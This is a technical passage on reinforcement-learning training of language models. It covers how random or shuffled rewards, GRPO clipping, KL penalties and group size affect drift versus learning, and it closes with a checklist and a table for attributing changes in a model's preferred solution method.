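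To test whether using Python mattered, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every response with a statement that it would use Python. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. Drift can therefore improve accuracy when it happens to favour a better method. In models without a useful coding habit, including Llama and OLMo models, random rewards usually brought little gain or lowered accuracy.

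Memorised test problems may also have contributed. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. But memorisation can't explain all the gains, because Mao and colleagues found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems.

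One set of experiments ran reinforcement learning on checkpoints from OLMo-2-7B's original training. At an early checkpoint, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. By the end of the main pretraining phase, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Soon after the start of the next phase, which used more carefully selected data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended with accuracies between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 checkpoints from this phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. A random-reward control therefore has to start from the same base model as the main run and use more than one seed.

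Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, attribute such differences to the model's accuracy, because a model that is usually right produces fewer wrong responses for random rewards to reinforce. Mao and colleagues tested whether accuracy was a sufficient explanation by training two neighbouring checkpoints on identical stored responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The quality of the responses cannot explain that gap, so the starting weights matter as well. This fits the influence formula, in which the effect of an update depends on how the model's gradients overlap.

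The content of the prompts mattered too. Random rewards raised accuracy even when random tokens replaced the questions and only the maths instruction remained. When Mao and colleagues removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%, close to the starting 20.5%. Training on prompts that contain no problem can therefore change how a model answers real problems, provided the prompts resemble the real task in some way.

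Mao and colleagues also prove that independent coin flips carry no information about which responses are correct. They compare two runs with the same random draws but different answer keys. Nothing in training depends on the key, so the runs are identical. Choosing the best run by test accuracy would break this independence, which is a reason to report the average over runs.

Random rewards also make the expected rate of self-reinforcement zero. In the earlier model, that rate contains the factor r − V, and when rewards are coin flips, every response's expected reward equals V. Sampling noise and any biases in the training algorithm remain.

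### Why clipping and KL matter

One such bias comes from GRPO's clipping rule, which stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, often 20%, since the policy sampled the batch. At 20%, a token that starts at 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, but a token that starts at 0.85 can never reach it because the limit would be 1.02, and a probability can't exceed 1. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore favours whatever the model already does often, even if the rewards are random.

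They tested this by disabling clipping in three ways. None produced a reliable gain, but the comparison is flawed because two of the methods also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight. The third removed clipping from the loss function, and its results varied widely across seeds, with some large gains.

Chen and colleagues ran repeated trials on the same model and reached the opposite conclusion. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary update signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

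That calculation is weaker evidence than the trials because it compares only sizes, not directions. With random rewards, the ordinary signal points in random directions and largely cancels out. If clipping pushed in a consistent direction with a seventeenth of the strength, its total effect would match the ordinary signal's after about 300 updates, since random steps add up only as the square root of their number. Neither study settles how much of the accuracy gain comes from clipping.

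The evidence about entropy is clearer. In Chen and colleagues' runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the limit on how far a token's probability can rise lowers entropy, while the limit on how far it can fall raises entropy. A clipped random-reward run therefore includes systematic changes as well as noise.

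Entropy can change even without clipping. Chen and colleagues analyse a policy with two options and random rewards. Its entropy tends to fall when the more likely option has a probability below 82.4% and to rise when the probability is higher. A change in entropy in the control run is therefore not a sign that something went wrong.

A KL penalty also keeps a random-reward control from being pure noise. With random rewards, all policies have the same expected reward, so the base model is the best policy under the penalised objective. The penalty therefore pulls the log-ratios back towards their starting values, and the control shows less chance drift than it would without a penalty. Shao and colleagues set the penalty to zero to avoid such confounding.

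The right settings depend on what the control is for. Keeping the main run's clipping and KL penalty shows what the whole recipe does without information about correctness. Removing the KL penalty and making only one update per batch is better for isolating sampling noise. The old and new probabilities are then equal at the update, so clipping has no effect, provided the same engine calculates both. Numerical differences between engines could still trigger clipping.

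Coin-flip rewards also change how often training produces a gradient. A group gives no gradient when all its rewards match, which happens less than 1% of the time with coin flips and groups of eight. With real rewards, most groups give no gradient on problems that the model nearly always solves. The control can therefore move the policy much more than the main run does, just because more of its groups produce a gradient.

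Shuffling the real rewards within each group avoids this problem. If two of eight responses are correct, two responses chosen at random receive the reward. The advantages keep the same values, but they no longer depend on which responses are correct. The number of rewards still depends on how hard the problem is, so Mao and colleagues' proof does not strictly apply. But each response's expected advantage is still zero, which removes self-reinforcement.

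### An action that training never tried

In most language-model experiments, nobody knows exactly how much reward each choice deserves. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues avoided this problem with a text game about keys and locks. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time. In 5% of games with a reliable kind of lock, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work, so a failed key could mean bad luck or a changed lock.

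After k failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This gives the hammer a 21% chance of working after one failure and 57% after two. The key's chances are 63% and 34%, so the key is the better choice after one failure, and the hammer is better after two if the player has one attempt left.

They trained small models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player who switched tools with these probabilities. They then applied GRPO and used teacher forcing to calculate the probability of every valid action at a fixed set of decision points, so the panel consists of actions instead of full solutions. After one failure, reinforcement learning lowered the hammer's share of the two options' combined probability from 22% to 10%. After two failures, it raised that share, as described earlier. Both changes count as learning because they favour the action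 with the higher expected reward.

When the scripted player rarely switched tools, most training runs learned to switch for all nine kinds of obstacle (53 of 210 runs) or for none (138), and only 19 learned it for some. In one successful run, the policy never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during reinforcement learning, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points, a shift of at least 6.6 nats in log-odds.

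That change came entirely through shared weights, but it wasn't drift. The policy had learned from other obstacles to switch tools after repeated failure, and switching also earned more reward on the obstacle where the policy had never tried it. Whether a change is drift depends on what the two options would earn, not on whether training sampled them, so even a solution that appears in thousands of rollouts can drift relative to another that earns the same reward.

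A better action can also lose probability at first, as the rarest switches did in the runs described earlier. None of those 90 runs learned to switch, but 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level did with four to eight times as much training. The early fall was not drift, because the options had unequal rewards. It was not learning in the usual sense either, because the policy had not yet sampled enough successes of the better action.

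Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. Runs with an expected count of about 10 had a 10% chance of success, compared with 50% at 35 and 90% at 80. These thresholds are specific to this game and training recipe, and the largest model had only 85 million parameters. OLMo-3-7B did not play whole games well enough for a similar test.

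The nine obstacles in a run usually succeeded or failed together, so they provided little more evidence than one obstacle would have. A panel of 100 problems that share a method could behave the same way. Tests of which solution wins should therefore use the number of runs as the sample size, rather than the number of problems.

### Changing group size and learning rate

Larger groups and smaller learning rates reduce sampling noise but do not remove self-reinforcement. Under Rad and colleagues' scaling rule, quadrupling the group size should halve the spread between runs. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter and taking four times as many steps should also halve it, if the errors in different updates are independent.

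*Direct From Darwin* (2026), a paper that derives training algorithms from evolutionary theory, describes a similar test. Selection alone can explain a trait that appears reliably in simulations without random sampling, but if the trait appears only with random sampling, genetic drift is essential to it. Language-model training cannot remove sampling entirely, but drift in a reference solution's likelihood probably doesn't depend on noise if it stays the same as groups get larger.

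The number of groups needs to stay fixed in this comparison, because the effect of having fewer groups could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of lower noise. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues compared group sizes with the same total of 102,400 attempts. Nine of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. At that size, the total covered only 400 problems. About 20 of those would have had a changed lock, so the policy could learn to switch from at most about 20 groups. Using each problem eight times, with new attempts each time, raised the number of successful runs to 10 of 10.

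With a lower learning rate, more of the small updates also disappear when the system rounds its weights to BF16. In the text game, lower-rate runs needed two to three times as many successful groups to learn the switch. It is therefore safer to compare runs at equal accuracy than at the same step.

If each run supplies one log-ratio, an 80% chance of detecting that the standard deviation has halved takes about 15 runs at each setting. Averaging the variance over many problems can reduce that number, but not by much if their log-ratios are correlated across runs. If this control costs too much for a large model, a smaller model trained with the same recipe is a reasonable substitute.

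### Attributing a change

The cheapest checks come first, because they can show that no control run is necessary:

1. Compare the change in the log-ratio with the scoring noise and with the drift of wording pairs. If it is no larger, there is no evidence of a change in method.
2. Run the training reward function on both solutions. If their rewards differ, a shift towards the higher reward is learning, even if training never sampled that solution. A shift the other way calls for a longer run before anyone draws a conclusion.
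3. If the rewards are equal, treat the change in the log-ratio as drift. Then check whether one method succeeds more often than the other on that problem. If so, training may favour its correct solutions because it favours the whole method, and accuracy may explain the drift.
4. Repeat the run with several seeds and record which solution gains in each.
5. Repeat it with shuffled rewards, using the same base model, clipping and KL penalty.
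6. Use the results to choose the next test from the table.

| Possible cause | Pattern across seeds | With shuffled rewards | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcement | The base model's favourite usually wins | No consistent winner | Drift remains with larger groups |
| Sampling noise | The winner varies | The winner still varies | Spread shrinks with larger groups |
| Clipping | Usually the same direction | Same direction | Drift disappears with one update per batch |
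| Other prompts | Often the same direction | No consistent direction | Drift changes when those prompts are left out |
| Penalties on wrong answers | Often the same direction | No consistent direction | Drift changes without negative advantages |

Drift in a single run can have several causes. If the average drift is 3 nats with real rewards and 1 nat with shuffled rewards, about 1 nat doesn't require information about correctness and the other 2 nats do. This division is only rough because the causes may interact.

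In Shao and colleagues' study, for example, the share of responses using Python rose from 65% to around 90% in the first 15 steps of training with rewards for correct answers, then fell to about 47% by step 150. Responses using code were more accurate at the start, so the early rise could have been learning. But code made up only about 76–80% of the base model's correct responses, so removing every wrong answer would have raised code's share to roughly that level, below the 90% it reached.

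The share of code also rose with random rewards, so the early rise does not require information about correctness. Learning is the best explanation for the later fall, because it happened with correct rewards while the model's ordinary-language reasoning was improving, and code remained dominant with random rewards. To find out how much of the early rise was drift, researchers could run several seeds and score code and prose solutions to problems where both methods succeed equally often.
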